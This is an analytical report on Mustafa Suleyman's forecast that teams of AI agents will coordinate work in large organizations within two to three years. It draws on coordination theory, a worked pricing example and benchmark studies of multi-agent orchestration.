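# Suleyman's forecast that AI agents will coordinate work across large organizations within three years

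## What Suleyman predicted and what he has said since

Mustafa Suleyman is the chief executive of Microsoft AI, the division that trains Microsoft's own artificial-intelligence models. In a February 2026 interview with the Financial Times, he predicted that AI would automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months, a forecast journalists were still asking him about in June. He also predicted that AI agents would be coordinating work inside large organizations within two to three years, which got far less notice. If the second forecast holds, it is the more consequential. Software that drafts a contract saves a lawyer some hours, but software that keeps the contract, the budget and the delivery date consistent with one another would do the work that now fills many meetings and the days of managers and project offices.

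Suleyman co-founded the research lab DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, and became a vice-president for AI at Google after it bought DeepMind. He then co-founded Inflection AI, which made the chatbot Pi, and moved to Microsoft in 2024 (Fortune, 2025). There he first ran the search engine Bing, the browser Edge and the assistant Copilot. His role changed after October 2025, when Microsoft signed a new contract with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that left Microsoft free to pursue the most advanced models by itself. Suleyman set up a "superintelligence" team, and told Fortune (2025) in December that Microsoft would need several years to get fully onto that path. Jacob Andreou now leads Copilot (Herrera, 2026).

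Much of what Microsoft sells to companies is software they already use for office work: Microsoft 365 (Word, Excel, Outlook), the chat and meeting program Teams, and Azure, which rents out computing power and storage. Microsoft's Foundry service offers developers about 11,000 AI models. In *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*, a June 2026 interview on The Verge's podcast Decoder, Suleyman said that 493 of the 500 largest companies keep and process most of their data on Microsoft's systems. Any agent that coordinates work in such a company will probably have to read mail, calendars and files stored on those systems.

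### Agents and teams of agents

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools, with limited human input. Suleyman explained the difference to the investor Seth Rosenberg in a 2024 podcast (the transcript, *Mustafa Suleyman Interview Defining AI Intelligence*, is misdated 2023). He gave the example of booking dinner for two, where the model has to check both diaries, find a free evening, choose a restaurant they both like with a table available, sign in to the booking service and enter a credit card. Each step is a function call, a request to another program in an exact format, and the steps have to come in the right order. Function calls leave less room for variation than a poem, which can be good in many ways, because a call with the wrong date books the wrong evening.

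Everything the model works from, including the results of earlier steps, has to fit into its context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at one time. The information for a dinner fits easily, but an insurance company's mail, contracts and minutes do not, which is one reason developers split large jobs among several agents. These agents exchange information as they work, and together they form a multi-agent system. An orchestrator, which may be an agent or an ordinary program, splits the job, gives each part to a worker agent and combines the results.

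Specialization is another reason. In the 2024 conversation, Suleyman thought it more likely that powerful systems with deep expertise in one field would come first, and that a system able to switch from marketing to medicine to law would come later. He also described a router, a component that passes each request to the model best suited to it. A router makes only one choice per request, while an orchestrator has a harder job because the tasks it assigns depend on one another. For example, the worker that drafts a delivery schedule needs figures from the worker that checks the stock. Coordination means managing these dependencies.

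### The Financial Times interview

The interview was published as an article and as a 21-minute video in which the newspaper's editor, Roula Khalaf, interviews him. The article was mainly about Microsoft's plan to build its own leading models and rely less on OpenAI's, which is also the subject of its headline, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Mustafa Suleyman plots AI ‘self-sufficiency’ as Microsoft loosens OpenAI ties*.

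Suleyman expected AI to reach "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks". *Microsoft AI CEO*, an article in The Decoder (a news site, not The Verge's podcast), quotes him as saying that "most of those tasks will be fully automated" within 12 to 18 months, referring to the computer work of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing people. That puts the deadline between February and August 2027.

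The second forecast reached the public mostly in paraphrase, and the paraphrases differ. According to reports of the article, agents will within two to three years coordinate better within the workflows of large organizations (the steps and approvals that a piece of work passes through), learn over time and act more autonomously. Reports of the video describe a bolder forecast. Stellar Moments' *Mustafa Suleyman on Humanist Superintelligence and Microsoft AI's Self-Sufficiency Mission* (2026), a written summary dated February 12, arranges his predictions in levels. The first is "professional-grade AGI" (artificial general intelligence), meaning a system that can do most of what an ordinary professional does in a day. The next is "organizational AGI", meaning coordinated teams of AGIs able to run large institutions, which is predicted "in the next two or three years".

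The summary puts only the time span in quotation marks. The rest is the summarizer's wording, and the summary also misspells Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that Suleyman discussed, as "Maltbook". A machine-written item based on a post on X, gentic.news' *Microsoft AI CEO Predicts Professional AGI Within 2-3 Years, Redefining Institutional Operations* (2026), has a very similar phrase, "coordinated teams running institutions", but applies the two-to-three-year span to professional-grade AGI. It may well be based on the same video, so it is weak confirmation. Still, the two texts contain different errors and agree on teams that run institutions, so Suleyman likely said something close to that.

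The forecast could therefore mean that agents will coordinate better within the workflows of large organizations, or it could make the stronger claim that teams of agents will be able to run large institutions. Counted from the interview, the deadline for either is between February 2028 and February 2029.

The two readings differ in what would confirm them as well as in ambition. The weaker reading sets no threshold for "better", so an insurer whose claims agent passes files to its payments agent without a clerk in between would already be some evidence for it. But the improvement has to happen inside organizations, so it depends on what companies install and permit. The stronger reading is about what agents are able to do. Teams of agents might be able to run a bank in 2029, but nobody would know if no board had let them try.

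Suleyman's other views suggest that he meant "run" in a modest sense. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) used AGI in its common sense, the point at which an AI matches people at all tasks, and used superintelligence for anything far beyond that. In the Financial Times interview, he said that nobody should build a superintelligence unless its makers were sure it would stay under human control. An institution run by agents would be consistent with this view only if the agents answered to people at the top.

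Suleyman based his reasoning on growth in computing power. He said the computation used to train leading models had grown a trillionfold in 15 years, and he expected it to grow another thousandfold in the next three. On Decoder he explained that test scores in text, code, images and audio have risen by a fairly steady amount with each tenfold increase in computation, so three more tenfold increases should bring three more gains. The three years match the far end of the coordination forecast, but the argument covers only how good a model gets at tasks that somebody can score. Stellar Moments' account of the interview contains no argument about whether ten such models, with different instructions and access to different files, would produce work that fits together.

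### His statements after February

On Decoder in June, the host, Nilay Patel, read the task forecast back to Suleyman and asked whether he still held to it. Suleyman objected that he had spoken of tasks, not jobs, a distinction he said labor economists have long made. He said a job is made up of many tasks, and a person whose routine tasks are taken over by a machine can spend more time on judgment. He is right about the wording, but his examples had become narrower. In February he meant most of what a lawyer or an accountant does at a computer, whereas in June he talked about sending an email, putting together a PowerPoint and "narrow administrative menial tasks". Okemwa (2026), in *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks*, called this a reversal, which is fair to the substance of what he said, though not to his exact words. The change also brought him close to Microsoft's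 chief executive, Satya Nadella, who, according to The Decoder, expected new and more demanding tasks to appear as AI took over existing ones.

Suleyman described a related use of AI on Decoder, though he made no forecast there about coordination. When Patel asked how he measured human-level performance, he described a daily briefing that his AI assistant writes from Teams conversations, email and document changes, with a list of next actions for him. He said it was better than what his chief of staff can produce. The example is relevant because finding out what is happening across an organization is part of coordinating it. But the assistant serves only Suleyman, who then acts. If two departments want the same engineers in March, the briefing may mention the conflict, but a person still has to resolve it.

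He also conceded that agents were not yet general-purpose but domain-specific, used for chat, coding, images or audio. By his own account, then, the AGIs that would form teams under the stronger reading of his forecast did not exist in June 2026.

Suleyman has described at length how Microsoft AI coordinates its work, but he described coordination among people and did not mention agents. Work there runs in cycles of six to eight weeks, and after each cycle the staff spend a week together in person. Each small, mixed squad pursues one mission under a "directly responsible individual", who is often not a manager. That role can rotate after two or three cycles. Managers coach and clear obstacles.

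In September, Suleyman used the word "coordination" in another sense when he urged the leading AI labs to coordinate with one another on safety, which would mean disclosing to third parties how capable their models are (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief*). On November 30 he told Axios that "if we can't align it we should not build it", according to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026). To align a model is to make it reliably do what its makers and users intend.

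On December 7, 2026, at Fortune's Brainstorm AI conference in San Francisco, he gave new dates for knowledge work. He said models would exceed human-level performance on "many, if not most, digital knowledge work tasks", which he thought "likely in '27, but certainly by '28". Lichtenberg (2026), in *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*, says this forecast allows slightly more time than February's. The latest date has moved from August 2027 to the end of 2028. It is also a different kind of claim, since a model can outperform people at a task for years before any company automates it. Suleyman added that these systems would be "incredible planners, decision makers with great judgment and taste". Running an institution takes all of these abilities, but he was describing what models can do, not how several of them would work together.

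He seems not to have renewed or withdrawn the two-to-three-year forecast in any of these appearances, but the new dates may still affect it. His February forecasts put organizational AGI 12 months after professional-grade AGI at the near end and 18 months after it at the far end. If Suleyman still expects the same order and gap, the far end of the coordination forecast moves from February 2029 to the middle of 2030. He has not said so, and the calculation assumes that teams of agents have to wait for individually capable ones, which fits the stronger reading better than the weaker one.

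### His earlier forecasts about agents

Some of Suleyman's older forecasts have reached their target dates. In the 2024 conversation with Rosenberg, he thought "systems that can really take actions" were about two years away. He said 80 percent accuracy was useless to consumers because one action in five would go wrong. They needed 99 percent (a difference that grows with each step in a chain), which he expected to take about a hundred times more computation in training. Until then, developers could give a model only a handful of options at each step, or look for problems where 80 percent accuracy was good enough.

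The Decoder's *Microsoft's CEO of AI Mustafa Suleyman predicts GPT-6 needed* summarized this as models that act "mostly autonomously" within two years, which is looser than what he said. He called full autonomy dangerous and undesirable in that conversation. He wanted "narrow veins of autonomy", in which an agent gets one specific goal and little freedom in how to reach it.

Two years after that conversation is mid-2026. The forecast was about right for software, since he said on Decoder that AI had reached human parity in coding in the previous six months. Outside software, his remark that agents were still domain-specific suggests that his cautious phrase "narrow veins" describes 2026 rather well.

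Suleyman described an early version of the coordination idea in the same conversation. He said that in a few years a personal AI would look after activities across its owner's whole life and "largely be coordinating with other AIs and other services". These agents would work for one person, so unlike in a large organization, nobody would have to approve a budget and no other department would have a claim on the same resources.

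In December 2025 he told Bloomberg that autonomous assistants could become reliably useful within six to 18 months, and that agents could handle the following year's holiday shopping, according to Particle.news' *Mustafa Suleyman Sets ‘Humanist Superintelligence’ Red Lines*. That range runs from June 2026 to June 2027. The date he had given in 2024 for agents that work was now the earliest date in that range.

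Another of his predicted dates has instead moved earlier. Suleyman long ago proposed a "modern Turing test" in which an AI is given $100,000 and must turn it into $1 million by inventing a product, building a business around it and marketing it. In 2024 he expected a system that could do this kind of thing "certainly before 2030". By December 2025 he expected it within two years, according to *Moonshots EP 216* (2025), a set of podcast notes. Two months later he told the Financial Times that he expected it in 2026. The test is relevant because even a tiny company has to coordinate its supplier, shipping and advertising, so an agent that passed would have done some coordination. He did not bring up the test on Decoder in June.

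A deadline that moves forward by a year in two months is loose, and "two to three years" should be read just as loosely. Suleyman acknowledged this uncertainty in *IA Summit 2024 Fireside Chat*, a recording of an event held by the venture capital firm Madrona. He said that the capabilities of the next couple of years were fairly clear, but that people could not yet fully predict what the world would look like in three to five. The coordination forecast falls between those two periods, and it is partly a forecast about the world, because large organizations have to change before agents can coordinate work in them.

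### Commercial interest and inside knowledge

Microsoft stands to gain if companies believe Suleyman's forecast. Customers who expect agents to coordinate their departments by 2028 have a reason to keep their data where Microsoft's agents can reach it, and investors have a reason to accept the cost of data centers. His interview with the Financial Times sounded partly like a sales pitch. *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months* (Angelo, 2026) quotes him as saying that people would be able to design an AI to suit "every institution, organization, and person on the planet". In the same interview, he argued for Microsoft having its own frontier models. An executive in his position was unlikely to predict a much longer timeline.

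Some of his statements don't serve his commercial interest. In 2024 he called agents with 80 percent accuracy unusable, which did nothing for sales. In the December 2025 interview he promised to stop work on any system with "the potential to run away from us", according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025). But a reputation for caution is worth money to a company that sells to hospitals and banks, and on Decoder he presented the careful choice of training data as something that enterprise customers want.

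Suleyman sees models before their release and knows how much computation Microsoft has planned for. At Brainstorm AI, he described training runs with 1,000 times today's computation as "baked into the system". Fortune reported that he is in regular contact with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He estimates that Microsoft is deliberately two or three months behind the most advanced labs, a gap too small to matter to a forecast measured in years.

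Suleyman has less inside knowledge of how large organizations work. His experience is in research labs, a startup and consumer products, and as late as December 2025 Bloomberg described him as Microsoft's consumer AI chief. Other people at Microsoft install the software at a bank and find out which approvals, access rights and habits get in its way. He draws on information outsiders lack when he predicts what a single model will be able to do in 2027, but he probably has only a small advantage over anyone who follows the published evidence in predicting that teams of models will coordinate a large company by 2029.

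## What coordinating a large organization involves

People usually notice coordination when it is missing, for instance when a plane lands and the airline has no free gate for it. *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (Malone and Crowston, 1994), which draws on economics, computer science and organization theory, defines coordination as managing dependencies. One activity depends on another when it needs the other's output, timing, approval or resources. Without dependencies there is nothing to coordinate, so a company of 10,000 people who each work alone would need less coordination than a restaurant kitchen. The definition covers computer programs as well as people, so it also applies to a company that uses both.

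### Kinds of dependency

Malone and Crowston sorted dependencies into kinds because each kind has its own ways of managing it. In one kind, several activities need the same limited resource, such as money, a machine or somebody's time. A company can serve whoever asks first, rank the requests, set budgets in advance, let a manager decide or have the departments bid. Assigning tasks belongs to this kind because workers' time is limited.

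One activity often produces what another uses. The first has to finish before the second can start, so somebody has to track progress and announce when the work is done. The output also has to reach the people who need it in a form they can use, such as a drawing in a file format that an engineer's software can open. Companies ensure this by setting a standard or by asking those people what they need.

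Activities can also depend on each other's timing. Some have to happen at the same time, such as people attending a meeting, and others must not overlap. If two programs read the same account balance at the same moment and each adds a deposit, the one that saves last erases the other's deposit.

Several activities can also serve one larger goal. Somebody chooses the goal and divides it into tasks, which is much of what managers do. Malone and Crowston did not consider their list complete. They added, for example, that two divisions selling to the same customer share a reputation, and that colleagues buying a rug for their office have to agree on its color.

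### Why size makes coordination harder

In the 1970s the organization theorist Jay Galbraith explained the structure of companies by the amount of information they have to process. If a company knew everything in advance, it could write a plan and follow it with hardly any communication. The more uncertain the work is, the more people have to tell one another while doing it. Rules cover the cases somebody foresaw, and managers decide the exceptions. When managers have too many exceptions to handle, the company can reduce the need for communication, for instance by keeping spare stock or giving one unit everything it needs to work alone. It can also increase its capacity to communicate through computer systems and direct contact between departments, and agents would mostly help in this second way.

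Galbraith was concerned with uncertainty, which he attributed to missing information. Daft and Lengel (1986) added equivocality, where people have the information but interpret it in conflicting ways. An agent that fetches more data reduces uncertainty, but it may not resolve conflicting interpretations.

The number of possible channels between pairs of people grows much faster than the number of people. Each of *n* people can talk to *n* − 1 others, so counting each pair once gives *n*(*n* − 1)/2 channels, which is 1,225 for 50 people and about 12.5 million for 5,000. A strict hierarchy needs far fewer. Everyone except the person at the top has exactly one boss, so 50 people need only 49 links.

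The drawback of the hierarchy is that it delays and distorts information. Suppose the 50 people are one head, seven managers and six staff under each manager. Then 1,029 of the 1,225 possible pairs are people in different teams, who can reach each other only through the head. A salesperson's question to a programmer passes through three other people. If each of them takes a day and passes on 90 percent of what matters, the programmer gets about 73 percent of it three days later. Real companies allow shortcuts such as project teams and phone calls, and some have removed layers of management.

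Agents that read and write quickly would shorten delays, but a company would still have to choose how much to centralize. Malone and Crowston describe mathematical models in which a system with a central decision maker takes less effort to coordinate than one with decentralized bidding, but is much more vulnerable to a single failure.

### Departments with different goals

Some of the distortion is deliberate. Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, traces this idea to Richard Cyert and James March's 1963 book *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*, which holds that individuals have goals and "collectivities of people do not". Sales staff want orders, while finance staff want margins. Departments tend to slant information that bears on a decision, and the people who receive it learn to discount it.

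In an earlier book, March and Herbert Simon had listed problem solving, persuasion, bargaining and politics as ways of dealing with such conflicts, according to the review *Content and process* (2023). Cyert and March thought companies never fully resolve their conflicts and get by with partial remedies. Each department decides its own matters, and spare resources make it less urgent to choose between demands. Companies also pursue conflicting goals one at a time. In *Attention and Organizations*, Jonaityte and Warglien give the example of a factory under pressure both to keep production steady and to satisfy customers, which can attend to one first and the other later.

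Routines help as well, because people who follow one accept their part in it and stop arguing about its purpose. People often bargain by making promises about policy. In Gibbons's example, a business school dean wins over a majority of the faculty by promising to favor strategy over finance.

Agents have no careers to protect, but they will still work against each other if one is instructed to win orders and another to protect margins. Malone and Crowston wrote that a programmer completely controls the incentives of a program module, and the company could tell both agents to maximize profit. Somebody would then have to settle the departments' original dispute by deciding how much margin a customer's loyalty is worth.

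### How a company changes a price

*Managerial and Customer Costs of Price Adjustment* (Zbaracki, Ritson and colleagues, 2004) measured the cost of changing prices at a billion-dollar American manufacturer with about 8,000 products and 1,400 customers. The company revised its list prices once a year, over several months that employees called the pricing season. A coordinator collected competitors' price sheets from the sales force, asked engineers which of the company's parts could replace a competitor's, and got costs from accounting or production. Analysts then simulated the effect on individual customers, in spreadsheets so large that they occasionally crashed the company's computers. Senior managers reviewed the result, and any change they made started another round.

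Gathering information and deciding on new prices took 5,025 hours of staff time in 1997. Information technology accounted for 2,112 of those hours and the vice-president for 70. In total, changing prices cost $1.2 million, or 1.22 percent of revenue. Nearly three-quarters of that went to explaining the new prices to customers and negotiating with them, and less than 4 percent to producing and distributing the price lists.

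Agents look well suited to the internal hours, because much of that work was collecting and calculating. But *The Anatomy of a Price Cut* (Zbaracki, Levy and Bergen, 2007) describes a disagreement over a price cut at the same company that more calculation would probably not have settled. New factories had lowered the variable cost of one product line by 30 percent, and everyone agreed its prices should fall. Marketing wanted to cut the list price by nearly a third, so that end customers and competitors would see the cut. Sales wanted to negotiate discounts with selected distributors, and one salesperson thought a general cut lowered prices on 80 percent of the business for no reason.

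Each department's view made sense given the customers it dealt with, and nobody at the company knew all the prices that major customers paid. One analyst thought an argument would end in punches. The vice-president had set up a task force with more members from marketing than from sales, and it recommended cutting list prices. He grudgingly accepted the recommendation, and list prices fell by about 25 percent.

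*When Truces Collapse*, a study of pricing at a manufacturing firm, found that routines contained the conflict between sales and marketing when price changes were small, but that large changes brought it into the open. Handling a routine annual price update well would therefore not show that agents could handle a 25 percent cut.

A hypothetical manufacturer sells a pump for $400 and wants to charge $430 from January 1. Sales estimates how many orders it will lose, finance calculates the margin, and legal checks the contracts, some of which require 60 days' notice. IT changes the price in the web shop, the order system and the invoicing software.

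Crowston developed a method for finding the dependencies in such a process, which AcaWiki's *A coordination theory approach to organizational process design* summarizes. He looked for familiar coordination mechanisms, for possible dependencies between resources, and for problems that suggested a dependency nobody was managing. For the pump, the main dependencies would be these:

| Dependency | In the price change | Who resolves it today | What an agent would need |
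|---|---|---|---|
| Task and subtask | The job includes an estimate, a margin calculation, a contract check, a notice and a software update | The pricing manager | The ability to split the job without gaps and choose a worker for each part |
| Prerequisite | Legal can't send the notice before finance settles the price, and the deadline is November 2 | A coordinator who chases late work | A record of finished steps that stays correct for months |
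| Transfer and usability | Sales estimates by customer, finance calculates by product, and IT works with product codes | Analysts who convert the spreadsheets | Access to each department's files, and agreed meanings for words such as "price" |
| Simultaneity | The shop, the order system and the invoices have to switch together | The IT manager in charge of software releases | A way to change all three, check them and undo everything if one fails |
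| Shared resource | A payroll project needs the same programmer in December | The head of IT | The authority to postpone payroll work, or access to someone who has it |
| Approval | The new price affects signed contracts | The finance director and a company lawyer | A recognized identity, limits on what it may approve, and a person who answers for it |
| Shared characteristic | There is one list price, but sales wants exceptions for large customers and finance wants none | A vice-president, after an argument | A way to bargain that doesn't hide information, and a point at which to ask a person |

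### Six requirements

Agents that took over this price change would have to divide the work so that the parts add up to the whole job. They would have to share information between departments that use different files and sometimes mean different things by the same word. They would also have to stay reliable over months of connected steps, because a wrong date in October can make the January price unenforceable for some customers. Some steps also require authority, which skill at calculating margins doesn't provide.

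If sales and finance each have their own agent, the agents have to behave well as a group. The finance agent shouldn't give in just because the sales agent repeats itself, and the two shouldn't settle on a deal that suits both departments but harms the company. Finally, agents have to fit into companies run by people. At the manufacturer, the most expensive part of a price change was dealing with customers, some of whom expected a visit. Many salespeople also had to carry out a price cut they thought was a mistake.

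If an agent fails to meet any one of these requirements, a person may have to step back in. An agent with perfect information but no authority over the programmer's time has to write to the head of IT and wait for an answer, as a human coordinator does now.

### OpenAI's scale and the stronger reading

OpenAI treated organizations as a stage of AI progress before Suleyman did. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that the company had shown its staff a scale with five levels. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists them: chatbots, which converse; reasoners, which solve problems at a human level; agents, which take actions; innovators, which aid in invention; and, at the top, organizations, or "AI that can do the work of an organization". OpenAI's leaders placed the company at the first level and close to the second.

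Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, objected that no level on the scale is called AGI. The omission had commercial consequences, because OpenAI's license to Microsoft at the time excluded any system that OpenAI's board declared to be AGI. Google DeepMind's scale compares AI with human performance, from "emerging" to "superhuman", and has no level for organizations.

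OpenAI's top level resembles the stronger reading of Suleyman's forecast, since both describe what AI is able to do. But OpenAI's short definition sets no minimum size, so it could cover a bookkeeping firm of three people. A single system might also qualify, whereas Suleyman reportedly described teams. An AI could meet the definition by doing a consulting firm's work while the partners still chose the clients and set the budget. Running a large institution includes those decisions, so the stronger reading requires more than OpenAI's definition does.

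OpenAI also ranked invention below organizational work. The pump example doesn't require an agent to invent anything, so under the weaker reading, the forecast could come true even if no agent can invent.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described AI progress differently in a July 2026 interview, as three waves, according to a Chinese-language summary, *奥尔特曼最新访谈* (茄子, 2026). The first two were chatbots and coding agents. The third, still to come, was persistent agents that work independently for long periods, like AI employees or colleagues. These agents would still have to coordinate with their colleagues.

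In *The future of the firm* (dated October 28, 2026, on OpenAI's *Intelligence Age* page), OpenAI employees Asirvatham and Mokski, writing in their own names, ask how a company's structure would change as AI enters the org chart "beneath, beside, and between us". They also ask whether firms will have more or less red tape. More is quite possible, because if agents can write and answer approval requests with almost no effort, departments have less reason to limit how many they demand.

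### How to test the forecast

The weaker reading has no threshold, so somebody has to choose one before the deadline. A reasonable test is whether agents can move work through a process that crosses at least three departments of a large company for six months, with people handling only exceptions. Exceptions should make up less than 5 percent of cases, and errors should be no more common than in the year before. The hours staff spend supervising and correcting the agents should count as coordination. For the manufacturer's price changes, total coordination time would have to be well below 5,025 hours a year.

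The 5 percent should be measured by value as well as by number of customers. Five percent of 1,400 customers is 70, and if those are the largest 70, people may still be negotiating much of the revenue. A single company could be a showcase, so the test should require a dozen companies in several industries by February 2029. If departments work faster by then but employees still move work between them, the forecast will have failed even on the weaker reading.

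To satisfy the stronger reading of the forecast, agents would have to run a large institution, or at least a large division with its own budget, for a full financial year. They would set budgets, assign work and settle disputes between departments, while people acted only as a board does, for example by setting aims and approving the accounts. The year should include at least one decision as divisive as the manufacturer's price cut. The tiny company in Suleyman's "modern Turing test" would not count, because it has no departments.

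Few boards are likely to let AI agents coordinate a large organization by 2029. A company could instead run a shadow test, in which agents receive the same information as its managers for a year and record their decisions before the managers announce theirs. Outside judges would then compare the two sets of decisions. Even if the agents did well, the test would not show whether employees would have carried out their decisions. Gibbons quotes the executive Chester Barnard, who wrote in 1938 that in good organizations "orders will not be issued that cannot or will not be obeyed". Managers learn which orders those are partly by giving some that fail, but agents in a shadow test can't learn this way because they don't give orders.

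## Dividing work among many agents

If a team of agents took over the pump's price change, an orchestrator would have to divide the job among them. By September 2026, OpenAI had run a team of 10,000 agents on one problem, but how useful a team is depends heavily on the job. In one large comparison, teams nearly doubled the success rate on financial research but halved it on a planning task.

### An orchestrator at work

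In June 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described an orchestrator in detail in *How we built our multi-agent research system*. The orchestrator is part of Research, a feature of Anthropic's assistant that answers questions by searching the web and a user's documents. A single agent searching step by step failed to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 share index, but a team of agents succeeded.

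The orchestrator reads the question, makes a plan and saves it outside its context window so that the plan isn't lost when the window fills up on a long job. It then splits the question and writes an instruction for each worker agent. Anthropic found that a good instruction contains a goal, a format for the answer, advice on tools and sources, and the boundaries of the task. When the orchestrator wrote only a short line about a semiconductor shortage, one worker looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's research on 2025 supply chains.

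The workers run in parallel, each with its own context window, and send back their findings. The orchestrator combines the findings and decides whether to start more workers or finish. At the end, a separate agent adds citations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent*.

The orchestrator must decide how many agents to use. Early versions of Anthropic's system started 50 for simple questions, according to excerpts published by the developer Simon Willison, who wrote that the article had ended his skepticism about such systems. Anthropic then gave the orchestrator rules of thumb: one agent for a simple fact, two to four for a comparison, and more than ten only for complex research.

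Deciding when to stop is also difficult, because models often mistake unfinished work for finished work and stop early. Clement Pang, who built an orchestration program called Intent, represents a job as a graph in which some tasks block others. When an agent finishes a task, the program shows which tasks this has unblocked, according to *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026), which reports on a talk Pang gave in November.

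On Anthropic's own test questions, a team with Claude Opus 4 as orchestrator and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 as workers did 90.2 percent better than Opus 4 alone. The team also used more tokens, the word fragments that models read and write and that AI companies usually charge for. A single agent used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a team used about 15 times as many. On a public test of difficult web searches, token use alone explained 80 percent of the variation in scores. Much of the team's advantage may therefore have come from using nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent.

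A list of board members is easy to divide because no part depends on another. In *The Code Agent Orchestra*, Osmani gives a small example with dependencies, where an orchestrator builds a web application. One worker sets up the data storage while another writes the rules for valid entries. A third needs both of their reports, so it waits until they finish. The job takes about 220,000 tokens. The orchestrator has to keep track of the dependencies itself, and careless instructions can lead two workers to change the same file.

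Most orchestrators are general-purpose models instructed to do the job. The Chinese lab Moonshot instead trained its Kimi K2.5 model to split jobs and start worker agents. According to Doubleword, a company that sells access to AI models, Moonshot reported that this system answered 4.5 times as fast as a single agent and scored 17.8 points higher on a web research test.

### Independent agents, discussions and hierarchies

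The simplest alternative is to let agents work independently and combine their results with an ordinary program. The agents don't have to wait for one another, but they also don't catch one another's mistakes. In a peer-to-peer discussion, the agents read and criticize one another's answers over several rounds. This can catch mistakes, but connecting every pair of ten agents takes 45 links, while an orchestrator with ten workers needs only ten.

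An orchestrator has to read what its workers send back, so it eventually reaches the limit of its context window. A layered hierarchy solves this by putting more orchestrators between the top one and the workers. Each handles one part of the job and passes up a summary, which can leave out details, just as summaries passed up through a company can.

Commercial products mix these forms. *Swarm (/swarm)*, Google's documentation for a feature of its coding program Antigravity, describes named agents that split a task and coordinate on a shared message board while a verifier checks their work.

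### How much faster a team can be

Suppose a job takes one agent one day, and a share *p* of it can run in parallel. The rest takes 1 − *p* of a day however many agents there are, and *n* agents finish the divisible share in *p*/*n* of a day. The team is therefore faster than one agent by a factor of at most

1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If 80 percent of a one-day job is divisible, ten agents need 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 days, so they are about 3.6 times as fast as one agent. Even an unlimited number of agents could not be more than five times as fast, because the indivisible fifth still takes a fifth of a day.

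These figures leave out the time spent coordinating. If each additional agent adds work equal to 1 percent of the original job, for example because the orchestrator has to read one more report, the best team has nine agents and is 2.7 times as fast as a single agent. A team of 80 takes exactly as long as one agent. Large teams therefore make sense only if each agent adds very little coordination work or the agents don't all report to the same place.

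The formula also assumes that the divisible share of the work splits evenly, which it rarely does. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates a job as a graph of steps, where each step can start only after the steps it depends on are complete. A coordinator starts another agent on a ready step whenever an agent runs out of ready steps of its own. If only six steps are ready, a seventh agent has nothing to do.

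In a company, some of the time that can't be shortened by dividing the work is spent waiting. If the pump's price change takes 90 days to prepare and customers then have a right to 60 days' notice, agents can shorten only the 90 days. Even if the work divided perfectly and coordination took no time, the change would take 60 days instead of 150, which is at most 2.5 times as fast.

### Teams and single agents on the same budget

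In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT tried to separate the effect of dividing work from the effect of using more computation. They gave single agents and teams the same tools and instructions and a matched reasoning budget, averaging 4,800 tokens per attempt. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with known answers, and compared 260 combinations of model, benchmark and structure.

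On tasks for an entry-level financial analyst, single agents succeeded 34.9 percent of the time and teams with an orchestrator succeeded 63.1 percent of the time, a relative gain of 80.8 percent. In a team, one agent could read regulatory news while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations.

In planning tasks in the game Minecraft, by contrast, single agents succeeded 56.8 percent of the time, compared with 28.2 percent for teams with an orchestrator and 17 percent for groups of independent agents. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. In a team, one agent handled the recipe and another checked an inventory that all of them could already see, so only the third did anything useful.

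WorkBench, which tests common business activities with 16 tools, is the benchmark closest to Suleyman's forecast. How the agents were organized made little difference on it. Single agents succeeded 62.9 percent of the time, peer-to-peer teams 66.4 percent and teams with an orchestrator 62.1 percent. Across all benchmarks and team structures, teams did on average 0.3 percent worse than single agents.

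| Structure | Who exchanges information | Average success | Turns per attempt | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Nobody | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1 |
| Independent agents | Each agent sends its result to a program that joins them | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Peer-to-peer | Every agent with every other, in rounds | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Orchestrator | The orchestrator with each worker | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
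| Hybrid | As above, and some workers with one another | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

Kim and colleagues estimated the error factor from the agents' logs as the extra work that coordination failures cause. A factor of 17 for independent agents therefore doesn't mean they gave 17 times as many wrong answers. They failed at 63 percent of tasks, about 1.2 times the 53.4 percent for single agents. The factor is lower with an orchestrator, which checks the workers' results before combining them.

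Kim and colleagues also suggest that adding agents tends to do harm once a single agent succeeds at about 45 percent of tasks. If so, teams become less useful as models improve. But the evidence for an exact threshold is thin. The peer-to-peer teams gained slightly on WorkBench, where single agents were already well above 45 percent, and the statistical term the researchers used to calculate the threshold was no longer significant under stricter tests. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) also criticizes the study for matching token budgets only on average, without capping any single attempt.

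In most later comparisons, teams were no more accurate than single agents given the same amount of computation. *PACE* (2026) lists several, including one with 23 models and 5,500 runs in which debate between agents often did no better than asking a model repeatedly and taking the majority answer. In *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team of a planner, an executor and a critic tied with one agent at 73.9 percent, even with two to three times as much computation.

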